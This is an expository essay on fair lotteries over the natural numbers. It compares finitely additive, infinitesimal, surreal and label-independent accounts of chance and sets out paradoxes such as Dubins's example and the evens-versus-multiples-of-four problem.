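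Such a loss is impossible if the exchanges' stakes have a finite total, because the gains and losses across all the tickets then add up to zero. That restriction does not protect someone with zero prices, who would give away a bet paying 1/2 on ticket 1, 1/4 on ticket 2, 1/8 on ticket 3 and so on, and would again be certain to lose. Relative betting quotients are therefore safer than zero prices, but only if one restricts which infinite collections of bets are allowed.

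### Two draws, each almost surely larger

Finite additivity also causes problems that don't involve betting. Let X and Y be the results of two independent fair draws from the natural numbers. If Y is 5, then X is larger unless it is one of the numbers from 1 to 5, which have a combined probability of 0, so X is larger with probability 1. The same is true for any other value of Y. But by the same reasoning, whatever value X has, Y is larger with probability 1.

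Two players draw one number each, and the larger number wins a prize. Before looking, they may think their chances are equal. As soon as either player looks at their own number, that player becomes certain that the other has won, and both can know this in advance.

The principle that fails here is called conglomerability. Take a partition, meaning a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as Y = 1, Y = 2, Y = 3 and so on. Stewart and Nielsen (2021), in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, define a probability P as conglomerable in a partition if, for every event A,

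the lowest value of P(A given E) ≤ P(A) ≤ the highest value of P(A given E),

where E ranges over the possibilities in the partition. If the values approach a bound without reaching it, that bound takes the place of the lowest or highest value.

Let A be the event that X is larger than Y. Its probability is 1 given any value of Y, so conglomerability in the values of Y requires P(A) = 1. But its probability is 0 given any value of X, so conglomerability in the values of X requires P(A) = 0. These requirements are incompatible, and the natural answer of 1/2 violates both.

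Under countable additivity, this cannot happen with a list of possibilities that all have positive probability. As Wenmackers explains, the law of total probability then makes P(A) the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each possibility, so P(A) must lie between the lowest and highest of them. In the fair lottery every weight is zero, so there is no such average.

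The paradox looks different if one takes limits last, as Jaynes recommended. Suppose X and Y are independent fair draws from 1 to N. They are equal with probability 1/N, and otherwise each is equally likely to be larger, so P(X > Y) = (N − 1)/(2N), which approaches 1/2. If Y is instead drawn from 1 to N², the probability is (N − 1)/(2N²), which approaches 0.

| Range of X | Range of Y | Limit of P(X > Y) |
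|---|---|---|
| 1 to N | 1 to N | 1/2 |
| 1 to N | 1 to 2N | 1/4 |
| 1 to N | 1 to N² | 0 |
| 1 to N² | 1 to N | 1 |

In every row, both draws are fair and independent for each N, and each draw on its own gives natural density in the limit. For any fixed value of Y, the probability that X is larger also approaches 1 in every row, including the row where the overall probability approaches 0. The overall probability therefore depends on the joint limiting family, meaning the growing finite grids of pairs used to calculate proportions, and the fairness and independence of the draws are not enough to determine which family to use.

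The finite draws also show how the paradox arises. If both numbers are between 1 and 100, X is larger with probability 0.95 when Y is 5 but only 0.05 when Y is 95. As N grows with Y fixed, both probabilities approach 1. But for every N, about half of the possible values of Y are above N/2, and for those values X is more likely to be smaller than Y. Taking the limit separately for each value of Y leaves these cases out.

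### A verdict known in advance

The two-draw paradox involves conditioning on events with probability zero, such as Y = 5, for which the ratio formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. The statistician Lester Dubins sent de Finetti an example that conditions only on events with positive probability, so the paradox in it can't be blamed on 0/0.

Someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two lotteries over the natural numbers. If it lands heads, the lottery is fair. If it lands tails, the lottery is geometric, and ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ. You see the winning ticket but not the coin. Suppose ticket 3 wins. The probability of tails and ticket 3 is 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, while the probability of heads and ticket 3 is 1/2 × 0 = 0. Ticket 3 therefore has a positive probability, and given ticket 3, the geometric lottery is certain. The same calculation works for every ticket, so before the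 draw you give each lottery probability 1/2 but know that you will soon be certain of the geometric one.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld called this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in 1996. It can cost you money. Suppose you pay 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if the lottery is fair. Once you see the ticket, you think the bet is worthless and will give it back for nothing. You are certain to lose 0.50 in only two transactions, rather than infinitely many. Stewart and Nielsen describe a version that Seidenfeld and Schervish published in 1983, in which you agree in advance to all the possible later transactions and only the one for the winning ticket goes ahead.

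You might even pay to avoid seeing the ticket. Suppose that after the draw you can pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if the lottery was fair. If you don't look at the ticket, you expect to gain 1/2 from the bet. If you look, you will refuse the bet whatever the ticket is, so beforehand you would pay up to 1/2 not to look.

A fair lottery with a million tickets causes no such problem. Drawing ticket 10 is then strong evidence for the geometric lottery, and drawing ticket 30 is strong evidence for the fair one.

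| Winning ticket | Probability that the lottery was fair |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.512 |
| 30 | 0.999 |

With a million tickets, draws below about ticket 20 favor the geometric lottery and draws above it favor the fair one, because 2²⁰ is close to a million. Adding tickets raises this threshold, but a fair draw is still almost certain to land above it. De Finetti's lottery has no such threshold, so every ticket is evidence for the geometric lottery.

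De Finetti thought examples like this are surprising only until one gets used to them. He suggested choosing a cutoff and betting on the geometric lottery if the ticket is at or below it, and on the fair lottery otherwise. By your prior beliefs, this strategy is right with probability 2047/2048 if the cutoff is 10, while always betting on the geometric lottery is right with probability 1/2. Raising the cutoff always improves the strategy, so there is no best cutoff. *Beyond finite additivity* accepts that the strategy is sound but objects that it does not resolve the conflict between your present and future beliefs. The strategy also requires you to bet against what you will believe once you have seen the ticket.

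Howson tried two solutions. He first blamed conditionalisation, the rule that after learning E, your new probability for A should be your old probability for A given E. He argued in 2014 that if you trust a way of updating and know that it will make your probability for A zero, your probability for A should already be zero. Since a probability of 1/2 for the fair lottery is reasonable, he concluded that conditionalisation is not trustworthy here. Howson (2018), in *Repelling a prussian charge with a solution to a paradox of dubins*, called conditionalisation "self-defeating" in such cases.

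In *Beyond finite additivity* he dismissed this solution as "a strategy of despair", because in Bayesian theory people learn from evidence by conditionalisation. He turned instead to his weaker axiom, which says that if every statement in a list has probability 1, then with probability 1 they are all true. For every n, the statement "if ticket n wins, the lottery is not fair" has probability 1, so with probability 1 all these statements are true. Some ticket must win, so the probability that the lottery is fair is 0 from the start. This restores agreement between present and future beliefs, but only by ruling out any positive probability for the fair lottery.

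### How far the failure extends

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved in 1984 that the failure in Dubins's example is widespread. Under quite general conditions, every probability that is finitely but not countably additive and takes infinitely many values is non-conglomerable in at least one countable partition. Countably additive probabilities are conglomerable in every countable partition.

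Defenders of de Finetti reply that countable additivity doesn't remove the problem. Stewart and Nielsen point out that, on de Finetti and Dubins's treatment of conditional probability, countably additive probabilities fail to be conglomerable in some uncountable partitions. Kolmogorov's account of conditional probability avoids this but has other difficulties. For example, the probability of an event A given an event of probability zero can depend on which set of alternatives the second event is taken to belong to. Requiring conglomerability only for countable partitions may therefore be as arbitrary as de Finetti thought countable additivity was.

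Easwaran's other argument relies on the principle that no lottery can give every ticket a better chance than another lottery with the same tickets. Stewart and Nielsen prove that, when every possibility in a partition has positive probability, this principle is equivalent to the law of total probability and strictly stronger than conglomerability. Someone who already accepts failures of conglomerability will therefore not find the argument persuasive.

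They use a variant of Dubins's example to show that it is stronger. In this variant, every ticket raises the probability of the geometric lottery above 1/2. Ticket 1 raises it to 1, ticket 2 to 3/4, ticket 3 to 5/8, and later tickets to values arbitrarily close to 1/2. Because 1/2 is the lower bound of these values, a prior probability of 1/2 still satisfies the definition of conglomerability, even though you know beforehand that your probability will go up.

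### Early counterexamples

Kelly's objection shows that countable additivity has a drawback too. Suppose you give probability 1/2 to the law that all ravens are black. The other 1/2 is the probability that a counterexample will turn up someday. Under countable additivity, there is a finite number N such that at least 99% of that probability is for a counterexample among the first N ravens. If you then see that the first N ravens are all black, your probability for the law rises to at least 0.99.

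For example, if the first counterexample has probability 1/4 of being the first raven, 1/8 of being the second, 1/16 of being the third and so on, ten black ravens are enough to raise the law's probability to 0.999. Your confidence comes partly from the assumption that any counterexample will probably appear early. Kelly thought this assumption needed more justification than mathematical convenience.

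Someone who treats all positions alike can model the position of the first counterexample as a fair draw. The chance that it is among the first million ravens is then zero, so after a million black ravens the probability of the law is still exactly 1/2. It stays there however many more black ravens appear, which means that if the law is true, this person never learns that it is.

With an intermediate prior, where half of the probability of a counterexample follows the geometric pattern and the other half is a fair draw, the probability of the law rises towards a limit of 2/3. Kelly's objection is therefore reasonable, but in this case the bias he complains about also makes it possible to learn the law.

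### Convergence to the truth without the axiom

A general theorem guarantees learning under countable additivity. Suppose someone makes an endless series of observations and gives every finite sequence of results a positive probability. As they observe more, their probability for any event that the full series determines converges to 1 if the event is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of series with total probability zero. Philosophers have used such theorems to argue that evidence leads Bayesian learners to the truth. Cory Juhl and Kelly replied in 1994 that this makes countable additivity "a powerful axiom for scientific realism".

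Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, show that the guarantee does not always require the axiom. One of their examples translates easily into ravens. There are three possibilities:

- With probability 1/2, exactly one raven is not black, and a kind of fair lottery determines its position.
- With probability 1/4, exactly one raven is not black, and its position follows the geometric lottery.
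- With probability 1/4, a separate fair coin toss determines whether each raven is black.

The probability that exactly one raven is not black is 3/4, but the probabilities of it being at each position add up to only 1/4, so countable additivity fails. Khan and colleagues still prove that the learner's probability for every event converges to the truth with probability 1.

The reason is that any finite number of observations looks the same whether the exception's position is drawn fairly or the law has no exceptions. In Kelly's case both possibilities had probability 1/2, so no evidence could separate them. Here the possibility that all ravens are black has probability 0, so there is nothing to confuse with the fair draw.

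After ten black ravens, this learner is more than 99.9% confident that exactly one raven will not be black. When a non-black raven appears, their confidence drops to 1/2, because the coin tosses are now an equally likely explanation. Further black ravens then bring it back towards 1. At every stage, the probability that the drop still lies ahead is at least 1/2. The learner will reach the truth, but there is no time by which they can expect their confidence to have settled.

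A stronger property, almost-uniform convergence, rules this out. It requires that, for any small probability, we can exclude a single event no more likely than that, and in all remaining cases the learner comes within any given margin of the truth by a time that depends only on the margin. Khan and colleagues show that this property can also hold without countable additivity. If the coin-toss explanation becomes less and less likely the later the exception appears, late drops become negligible. They construct uncountably many probabilities of this kind.

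In 2021 Michael Nielsen published a theorem that gave two conditions as necessary and sufficient for almost-uniform convergence. Every event must be close in probability to one that finitely many observations can settle, and countable additivity must hold for the time at which the learner's probability for an event first passes any given threshold. Khan and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary but together are not sufficient. They construct a learner for whom, for any fixed margin, excluding some unlikely event removes all the late drops larger than that margin, but no single unlikely event works for every margin.

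Nielsen's proof used a different event for each margin. Under countable additivity, one could combine these events by choosing them with probabilities below ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, which keeps their union's probability below ε. Without countable additivity, events with these probabilities can have a union of probability 1, as the tickets in de Finetti's lottery do. Khan and colleagues leave open what further condition would be enough.

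## Infinitesimal chances for each ticket

In a lottery with n tickets, each ticket has a 1/n chance of winning, and de Finetti's theory replaces this chance with its limit, zero. Another approach keeps the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and treats it as a single number, positive but smaller than every fraction 1/k. Every ticket then has an infinitesimal chance of winning, and with a suitable definition of infinite sums these chances add up to 1. According to *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018), de Finetti knew of this approach but rejected it as "a useless complication of language".

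### Sequences as numbers

A hyperreal number is a sequence of real numbers treated as one number. The real number 3 becomes 3, 3, 3, …, and addition and multiplication work term by term. Comparing sequences requires an ultrafilter, which classifies every set of positions as large or not large. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a large set of positions, and one is smaller than the other if its terms are smaller at a large set of positions.

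Let α be the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. For any real number, the terms of α exceed it at all but finitely many positions, and every such set of positions is large under the ultrafilters used here. So α is greater than every real number, and its reciprocal, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, is a positive infinitesimal. The usual rules of arithmetic still hold, so α − 1 is smaller than α, and α × (1/α) is 1.

The ultrafilter also settles comparisons that hold at some positions and fail at others. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … equals 0 if the odd positions form a large set and 1 if the even positions do. Without the ultrafilter, division would fail, because 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, … would both be nonzero but have a product of zero. The ultrafilter prevents this by making one of the two factors equal zero.

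Every finite hyperreal number is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part. The standard part of 1/2 − 1/α is 1/2, and that of 1/α is 0. Mathematicians call number systems with infinitesimals non-Archimedean.

### Counting the tickets

Wenmackers and Horsten use these numbers to measure sets of tickets. They represent each set by a sequence with 1 for each ticket in the set and 0 for each ticket outside it, so the even numbers give 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …. This sequence of totals, read as a hyperreal number, is the set's numerosity, a notion of size that Benci introduced in 1995. The set of all tickets has numerosity 1, 2, 3, …, or α. A set's probability is its numerosity divided by α.

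At position n, this division gives the set's share of the numbers from 1 to n. The probability is therefore the whole sequence of these shares, treated as a single number, whereas natural density is the sequence's limit.

| Set | Members up to n, for large n | Numerosity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets 3 and 7 | 2 | 2 | 2/α |
| All tickets except 5 | n − 1 | α − 1 | 1 − 1/α |
| Even numbers, if the even cutoffs are large | n/2 | α/2 | 1/2 |
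| Even numbers, if the odd cutoffs are large | (n − 1)/2 | (α − 1)/2 | 1/2 − 1/(2α) |
| Squares | √n, rounded down | At most √α, and less than 1 below it | About 1/√α |

The even numbers have two possible probabilities because ticket 1 comes before ticket 2. When the cutoff n is odd, the numbers from 1 to n include one more odd number than even numbers. If the set of odd cutoffs is large under the ultrafilter, the odd numbers therefore have probability 1/2 + 1/(2α) and the even numbers have probability 1/2 − 1/(2α). If the set of even cutoffs is large, both have probability exactly 1/2.

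When a set has a natural density, the standard part of its probability is that density. The probability and the density cannot always be equal, since adding one ticket to a set raises its probability by 1/α but leaves its density unchanged. If a set has density 1/√2, its probability never equals its density but differs from it by an infinitesimal, because the set's share of the numbers from 1 to n is a ratio of whole numbers and so differs from 1/√2 at every n.

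### A sum that returns 1

Ordinary infinite sums do not work for these chances. Adding the chances one ticket at a time gives 1/α, 2/α, 3/α and so on, and the total is still infinitesimal after any finite number of steps. These totals have no least upper bound that could serve as the infinite sum, because if b is an upper bound, so is b − 1/α. Countable additivity therefore has no meaning here, because it refers to a sum that does not exist.

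Benci and colleagues define the sum of infinitely many chances differently. They add the tickets' chances within each finite lottery, where the total is always 1, and treat the resulting sequence 1, 1, 1, … as the number 1. The same method works for the probabilities of any non-overlapping sets into which the tickets are divided. This follows Jaynes's advice to take the limit last. It also fits Wenmackers and Horsten's diagnosis of de Finetti's theory, which is that rounding 1/α to zero is harmless for one ticket, but the rounding errors accumulate over infinitely many.

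However, the total depends on the ultrafilter as well as the chances being added. Every even ticket has a chance of 1/α, but the sum over the even tickets can be either 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α). Unlike an ordinary sum of positive terms, this total also depends on which finite sets one uses for the partial sums.

### Where the limiting family enters

Benci and colleagues make this choice explicit. In their general theory, the conditional probability of an event given any finite set of tickets is an ordinary real number, and the event's probability is a generalised limit of these numbers. The limit is taken over a directed set, a collection of finite sets that together cover all the tickets and in which any two sets are contained in a third. Every limiting family is a directed set.

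With the sets {1, …, 2m}, the even numbers have probability exactly 1/2. With {1, …, 2m − 1}, they have probability 1/2 − 1/(2α). With {1, …, m!}, where m! is the product of the numbers from 1 to m, each of the k remainder classes for division by k has probability exactly 1/k, for any k. This is because m! is a multiple of k once m reaches k, so each class contains exactly 1/k of the tickets.

Benci and colleagues offer the factorial family to anyone who wants these exact values. In their earlier paper, Wenmackers and Horsten saw no convincing reason to prefer any such restriction and treated each free ultrafilter as a different way to draw a number fairly.

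Other choices of finite sets change the probabilities more drastically. Suppose the sets are the first 3, 6, 9, … entries of the list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …, which has two odd numbers for every even one. All tickets still have the same infinitesimal chance, but the even numbers have probability exactly 1/3. Probabilities therefore still depend on the limiting family when infinitesimals are allowed, although infinitesimals make smaller effects of that choice visible than real numbers can.

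### What positive chances make possible

The lottery now satisfies regularity, which requires every possible outcome to have a probability above zero. It also satisfies a stronger principle, that a set always has a higher probability than any of its proper subsets. In God's lottery, for example, a multiple of three is more likely to be drawn than a multiple of six. The 999,900 tickets from 101 to 1,000,000 have a combined probability of 999,900/α, while the first 100 have 100/α.

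*Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2018) describes three problems with zero chances that regularity removes. First, if someone learns that the winner is ticket 1, 2 or 3, ticket 1 should have a chance of 1/3. The ratio formula gives 0/0 if every ticket has chance zero, but it gives (1/α) / (3/α) = 1/3 if every ticket has chance 1/α. Second, a ticket has a positive expected value, so owning one is better than owning none. Third, someone who sees a ticket win can update their beliefs by the usual rule, because the evidence had a positive probability.

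That last advantage does not extend to Dubins's example, in which a coin toss chooses between a fair lottery and one that gives ticket n probability 1/2ⁿ. If ticket n wins, the probability that the lottery was fair is now

2ⁿ / (α + 2ⁿ).

This is infinitesimal for every n, because 2ⁿ is finite and α is infinite. The threshold, which was near ticket 20 in a lottery with a million tickets, is now log₂ α, which is larger than every ticket number. So you still know before the draw that you will become almost certain that the ticket came from the geometric lottery. The two-draw paradox also remains. If Y is 5, for example, X is larger with probability 1 − 5/α.

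### Why shifts no longer preserve probability

Adding one to every ticket number turns the set of all tickets into {2, 3, 4, …}. This set lacks ticket 1, so its probability must be less than 1 under regularity. Therefore, no regular probability on all the tickets can be exactly shift-invariant.

Shift invariance fails by at most an infinitesimal. Among the numbers from 1 to n, a shifted set has as many members as the original has among the numbers from 1 to n − 1, so its count is either the same as the original's or one lower. Shifting a set by one place therefore lowers its probability by either 0 or 1/α. This leaves the standard part unchanged, so someone who needs exact shift invariance can take standard parts, which gives a finitely additive probability of de Finetti's kind on every set. Benci and colleagues prefer infinitesimals but regard de Finetti's solution as equally valid.

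### How far two ultrafilters can disagree

Wenmackers and Horsten replied to the charge that the choice of ultrafilter is arbitrary by writing that a different choice changes probabilities only by infinitesimals. This is true of the even numbers and every other set with a natural density, but Kremer (2014), in *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries*, pointed out that the probabilities of some sets vary far more.

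For example, the numbers that begin with 1 have probability 1/9 + 8/(9α) if the powers of ten form a large set of cutoffs, but 5/9 − 1/(9α) if the cutoffs 2, 20, 200, … form a large set. The difference is about 4/9.

The factorial family does not prevent such disagreements. Let D contain every second block of numbers between consecutive factorials: 3 to 6, 25 to 120, 721 to 5,040 and so on. Up to 7!, D makes up 88% of the numbers, but up to 8! it makes up only 11%. In general, its share of the numbers up to m! is at least 1 − 1/m when m is odd and below 1/m when m is even. One ultrafilter can therefore give D a probability infinitely close to 1, and another can give it a probability infinitely close to 0, while both give every remainder class its exact value.

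Kremer's point corrects the reply, but it does not favour de Finetti's theory, because the probabilities of sets without a density vary at least as widely there. The indeterminacy that only infinitesimals introduce affects sets such as the even numbers, for which the real-valued limits along all these ultrafilters agree.

### More information than the lottery supplies

Pruss objects that infinitesimal probabilities "carry more information than is determined by the plausible kinds of constraints". He splits each probability into its standard part and an infinitesimal remainder, then multiplies all the remainders by the same positive real number. If that number is 2, each ticket's chance changes from 1/α to 2/α, and the chance that ticket 5 loses becomes 1 − 2/α. If the even numbers had probability 1/2 − 1/(2α), they now have 1/2 − 1/α.

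The new probabilities are still finitely additive and regular. They rank all events in the same order as the original ones and lead to the same preferences between finite combinations of bets with real-valued stakes. A person's preferences between such bets therefore cannot reveal whether a ticket's chance is 1/α or 2/α.

A defender can answer that α tickets with chances of 2/α would add up to 2 under the new infinite sum. But another of Pruss's theorems avoids this objection. In a sufficiently rich system of hyperreals, one can replace infinite and infinitesimal numbers with others of the same kind while preserving every sum and product and leaving the real numbers unchanged. The replacement changes α and 1/α together, so the total remains 1.

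Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, reply that Pruss's rescaled probabilities are "external". The transfer principle, which carries basic truths about real numbers over to the hyperreals, applies only to "internal" objects, and Bottazzi and Katz regard only internal objects as relevant to modelling. However, Wenmackers and Horsten's probability function is external too, because it is defined on the ordinary sets of natural numbers. Bottazzi and Katz answer that probabilities of this type come from an internal function and that only their domain is external. That may be a reason to prefer the original function to a rescaled one, but it comes from the mathematical method, not from the description of a fair draw.

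### Events that look alike

In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued against regularity using the example of a fair coin tossed once a second forever. He compared the event that every toss lands heads with the event that every toss after the first lands heads. The first event requires the second and also requires heads on the first toss, so it is half as probable. Yet each event is an endless run of heads at one-second intervals. If events that are alike in this way must have the same probability, that probability equals half of itself, so it must be zero.

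Under the theory of Benci and colleagues, the probabilities differ because the first event contains only the sequence of all heads, while the second also contains tails followed by all heads. The philosopher Ruth Weintraub objected that Williamson's argument depends on relabelling the tosses, which infinitesimal probabilities do not allow. Matthew Parker replied that an event's chance should depend on its intrinsic features, and that the differences Weintraub found are extrinsic. He regards it as a defect if "perfectly symmetric events under perfectly symmetric circumstances" must have different chances.

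Suppose the organisers withdraw ticket 1 from the lottery. Each remaining ticket's chance rises slightly, from 1/α to 1/(α − 1). But if they then subtract one from every remaining number, the tickets are again 1, 2, 3, …, as in the original lottery. Someone who thinks that only the list of tickets matters would expect each chance to be 1/α again.

Bottazzi and Katz answer that Williamson and Parker confuse a process with one model of it. A vast number of coin tosses is an informal idea, and the natural numbers are only one way to represent it. Another is to use an infinite hyperreal whole number H. Then H − 1 tosses remain after the first, so the two runs of heads have different lengths and nobody should expect them to be equally probable. A lottery with H tickets behaves like a finite one in that relabelling the tickets leaves probabilities unchanged and a part is always less probable than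 the whole.

This is a reasonable answer for coin tosses, since no experiment shows that an unimaginably long series must have the structure of the natural numbers. It is less helpful for a lottery whose tickets are, by definition, the natural numbers. A lottery on 1, …, H also contains tickets with infinite numbers, and the set of ordinary natural numbers is external, so the model assigns no probability to the winner being one of them. Wenmackers and Horsten considered a lottery of this kind and called it a solution to a different problem. For the original lottery, defenders of infinitesimals must accept that some relabellings change probabilities.

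### Returning to real numbers

Thong (2022), in *Underdetermination of Imprecise Probabilities*, argues for giving up regularity instead. In a fair lottery with n tickets, 1/n is the only correct chance for each ticket. Over the natural numbers, regularity requires a positive infinitesimal, but the description of the lottery does not determine which one, and anyone calculating an expected utility has to pick one. Thong argues that neither imprecise probabilities nor bare comparisons between events solve this problem. The problem disappears if probabilities must be real numbers, because zero is the only non-negative real number smaller than every 1/n.

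This determines the chance of a single ticket but not the probability of drawing an even number. That probability is just as undetermined when the tickets have equal real chances as when they have equal infinitesimal ones. Bottazzi and Katz make a similar point about a fair spinner, a pointer that can stop anywhere on a circle. The usual real-valued measure gives each arc a probability proportional to its length and leaves the probability of some very irregular sets undefined. Mathematicians can extend it to more sets in many incompatible ways, even if they require that rotations leave probabilities unchanged. The probabilities are unique if one considers only finite combinations of arcs and points.

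### An explicit size for simple sets

Restricting the events also works when each ticket has an infinitesimal chance. *Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers* (Harris, November 2026) gives the sizes of a limited class of sets using a formula that requires no ultrafilter. John Conway's surreal numbers include all the real numbers, as well as infinite numbers such as ω and infinitesimals such as 1/ω.

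Benci and colleagues explained that ω cannot be the size of the whole set of tickets if it is the smallest infinite number, as it is in Cantor's theory of ordinals, because the set of even numbers must already have an infinite size and the whole set must be larger. This objection does not apply to the surreals, where ω − 1, ω/2 and √ω are all infinite and smaller than ω.

Harris considers eventually periodic sets, which are those one can obtain from a union of remainder classes by adding or removing finitely many tickets. He requires four things of their sizes:

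- A finite set's size is its number of members.
- The size of a union of two non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes.
- The set of all tickets has size ω.
- For every q, the q remainder classes on division by q have equal sizes.

Only one assignment of sizes meets these conditions. For example, the odd and even numbers have equal sizes that add up to ω, so each has size ω/2. Removing ticket 1, which has size 1, from the odd numbers leaves the set {3, 5, 7, …} with size ω/2 − 1. Dividing by ω gives a probability of 1/2 − 1/ω. In general, a set's size is the density of its remainder classes times ω, plus the number of tickets added to those classes, minus the number removed. The factorial family gives the same values, with α in place of ω.

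Unlike the sets with a natural density, the eventually periodic sets form an algebra, so if two events have probabilities, so does their overlap. But this algebra leaves out the squares, the primes and the numbers that begin with 1. Lynch and Mackey's broader theory, from which Harris takes the name "magnum" for these sizes, gives the squares size √ω. It relies on extending counting functions to infinite numbers, and there may be more than one way to do this.

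Much of the result depends on the condition on remainder classes, which already uses the order of the numbers. Pairing each odd number with the even number after it leaves no ticket unpaired, which suggests that the two sets are equally large. But pairing each even number with the odd number after it leaves ticket 1 unpaired, which suggests sizes of (ω − 1)/2 for the even numbers and (ω + 1)/2 for the odd ones. The condition rules out the second answer, just as choosing even cutoffs does for hyperreals.

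Listing the numbers in a different order gives a different unique answer. In the list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …, the even numbers occupy positions 3, 6, 9 and so on. If the fourth condition applies to positions on this list instead of to the numbers themselves, the even numbers have size ω/3 and probability 1/3, and the other three conditions still hold.

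## Treating all labellings alike: chance without additivity

In nearly every approach so far, reordering the tickets can change the probability of drawing an even number. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), the philosopher of science John Norton concludes that these approaches do not describe a fair lottery. He keeps LABEL, which he calls label independence, and gives up finite additivity.

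### Fairness without probabilities

Norton characterizes a fair lottery by label independence, which requires every true statement that bears on the chances to stay true however the labels are rearranged. He avoids defining it as a lottery in which all tickets have the same probability because that would assume that tickets have probabilities. If a roulette wheel is well made, for example, someone could peel off the numbers and stick them back in any order, and it would still be fair. This might change which number lies opposite the 3, but that has nothing to do with the chances.

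This requirement is compatible with finite additivity for a roulette wheel but not for the natural numbers, where it makes the multiples of three as likely as all the other numbers together and also as likely as only half of them. Norton concludes that the chances in an infinite lottery are not probabilities. He regards label independence as part of what "fair" means, and sees no comparable reason to require probabilities, only that we are comfortable and familiar with them.

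Choosing a preferred numbering and taking limits along it restores probabilities. Norton replies that this changes the problem instead of solving it. Bartha's relabelling shows that each numbering favours some tickets by the standard of another, so a lottery based on one numbering no longer chooses without favour.

The roulette wheel cannot show whether he is right, because a finite lottery fits both meanings of "fair". The difference between the two meanings matters only for infinite lotteries, and nobody has a working example of one.

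### A scale of chances

Under label independence, two sets of tickets have the same chance whenever some relabelling turns one into the other. Such a relabelling exists exactly when the sets have equally many members and leave out equally many tickets. Norton therefore needs only three kinds of value, plus V₀ for an impossible event and V₋₀ for a certain one.

| Set of tickets | Example | Chance | What to expect |
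|---|---|---|---|
| n tickets | {3, 7} | Vₙ (here V₂) | Generally does not happen |
| Infinitely many, with infinitely many left out | Even numbers; primes; powers of ten | V∞ | "As likely as not" |
| All but n tickets | All except 5 | V₋ₙ (here V₋₁) | Generally happens |

Label independence alone does not rank these values. Norton adds the assumption that putting more tickets into a set never lowers its chance, which gives

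V₀ ≤ V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ … ≤ V∞ ≤ … ≤ V₋₂ ≤ V₋₁ ≤ V₋₀.

Whether V₁ is strictly below V₂ depends on the physical process behind the lottery. In Norton's example, from steady-state cosmology, hydrogen atoms appear throughout infinite space, and the chance of one appearing in a region is proportional to the region's volume. If we cut space into equal cells, two cells have twice the chance of a single cell, but every infinite collection of cells has infinite volume. Given that the atom appears somewhere in a finite set of cells, the chances behave like ordinary probabilities, as in Rényi's theory.

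Norton's chances add up usefully for finite sets but do not add up for most infinite ones, which reverses de Finetti's solution. De Finetti can add the chances of infinite sets, such as 1/2 for the evens and 1/2 for the odds, but he gives every finite set a chance of zero.

### What the scale predicts

A value like V∞ needs some connection to what people should expect. Norton borrows this from probability theory, using Cournot's principle that events with a very low probability generally do not happen. We use this principle to understand the difference between a probability of 0.5 for heads and one of 0.4, since each makes a different share of heads almost certain in a long series of tosses. In Norton's version, the events that generally do not happen are those with finitely many tickets.

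Norton's rule predicts that the winning number will be larger than a million, or than any other given number. De Finetti's theory and the infinitesimal theory make the same prediction. But Norton's rule makes no prediction about whether the winner will be even, and it treats "a power of ten" and "not a power of ten" as equally likely.

Repeated draws produce stranger results. Suppose a thousand independent machines each draw a number, giving a list of a thousand numbers. Only finitely many possible lists contain no number above a million, so we should not expect to get one of them. Infinitely many lists consist of one number repeated a thousand times. If we also assume that an event with infinitely many lists is more likely than one with finitely many, then the machines are more likely to all draw the same number than to all stay at or below a million.

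Norton shows that label independence prevents us from recovering probabilities by running the machines and counting, as we would if we took even numbers in about half the draws as good evidence for a probability of 1/2. If we reorder the tickets on every machine so that five odd numbers come before each even number, the even tickets occupy positions 6, 12, 18, …. Relabelling each ticket with its position then turns "exactly n even numbers in N draws" into "exactly n multiples of six in N draws", so the two events must have the same chance for every n.

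So if the count of even numbers were likely to be close to N/2, the counts of multiples of six and of multiples of a thousand would be too. Division by three shows the difficulty, because each of the three remainder classes would have to make up about half of the draws.

Norton once went further and held that in N draws, every count of even numbers from 0 to N is equally likely, but he has retracted this. Swapping odd and even labels shows that n even numbers are as likely as N − n, but no relabelling connects any other counts. With two draws, for instance, "both odd" allows any odd first number to be paired with any odd second number, and relabelling the machines separately preserves this free pairing. "Exactly one even" does not allow free pairing, because it includes 1 followed by 2, and 2 followed by 1, but not 1 followed by 1. Comparing the chances of these two events would require further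 facts about the machines.

### The evens and the multiples of four

Norton and Parker (2021), in *An Infinite Lottery Paradox*, set out three claims that look reasonable separately but contradict one another:

- **Label independence**: relabelling the balls leaves the chances of outcomes unchanged.
- **Containment**: a multiple of four is strictly less likely than an even number.
- **Completeness**: every outcome has a chance, and one can compare any two chances.

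The conflict appears if we double the number on every even-numbered ball, then give the odd-numbered balls, in order, the numbers that are not multiples of four.

| Old number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New number | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 16 |

Every ball gets one new number and every number goes to one ball. The balls that had even numbers now have the multiples of four, so if each set has a chance, label independence makes the two chances equal. But containment makes them different, because the multiples of four are only some of the even numbers. The gap between the two sets is also large enough to matter. The remaining even numbers are 2, 6, 10, 14, …, and another relabelling swaps these with the multiples of four, so label independence gives them the same chance too.

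| | Even number | Multiple of four | What goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural density | 1/2 | 1/4 | Label independence |
| Norton | V∞ | V∞ | Containment |
| Parker | No value | No value, but less likely than an even number | Completeness |

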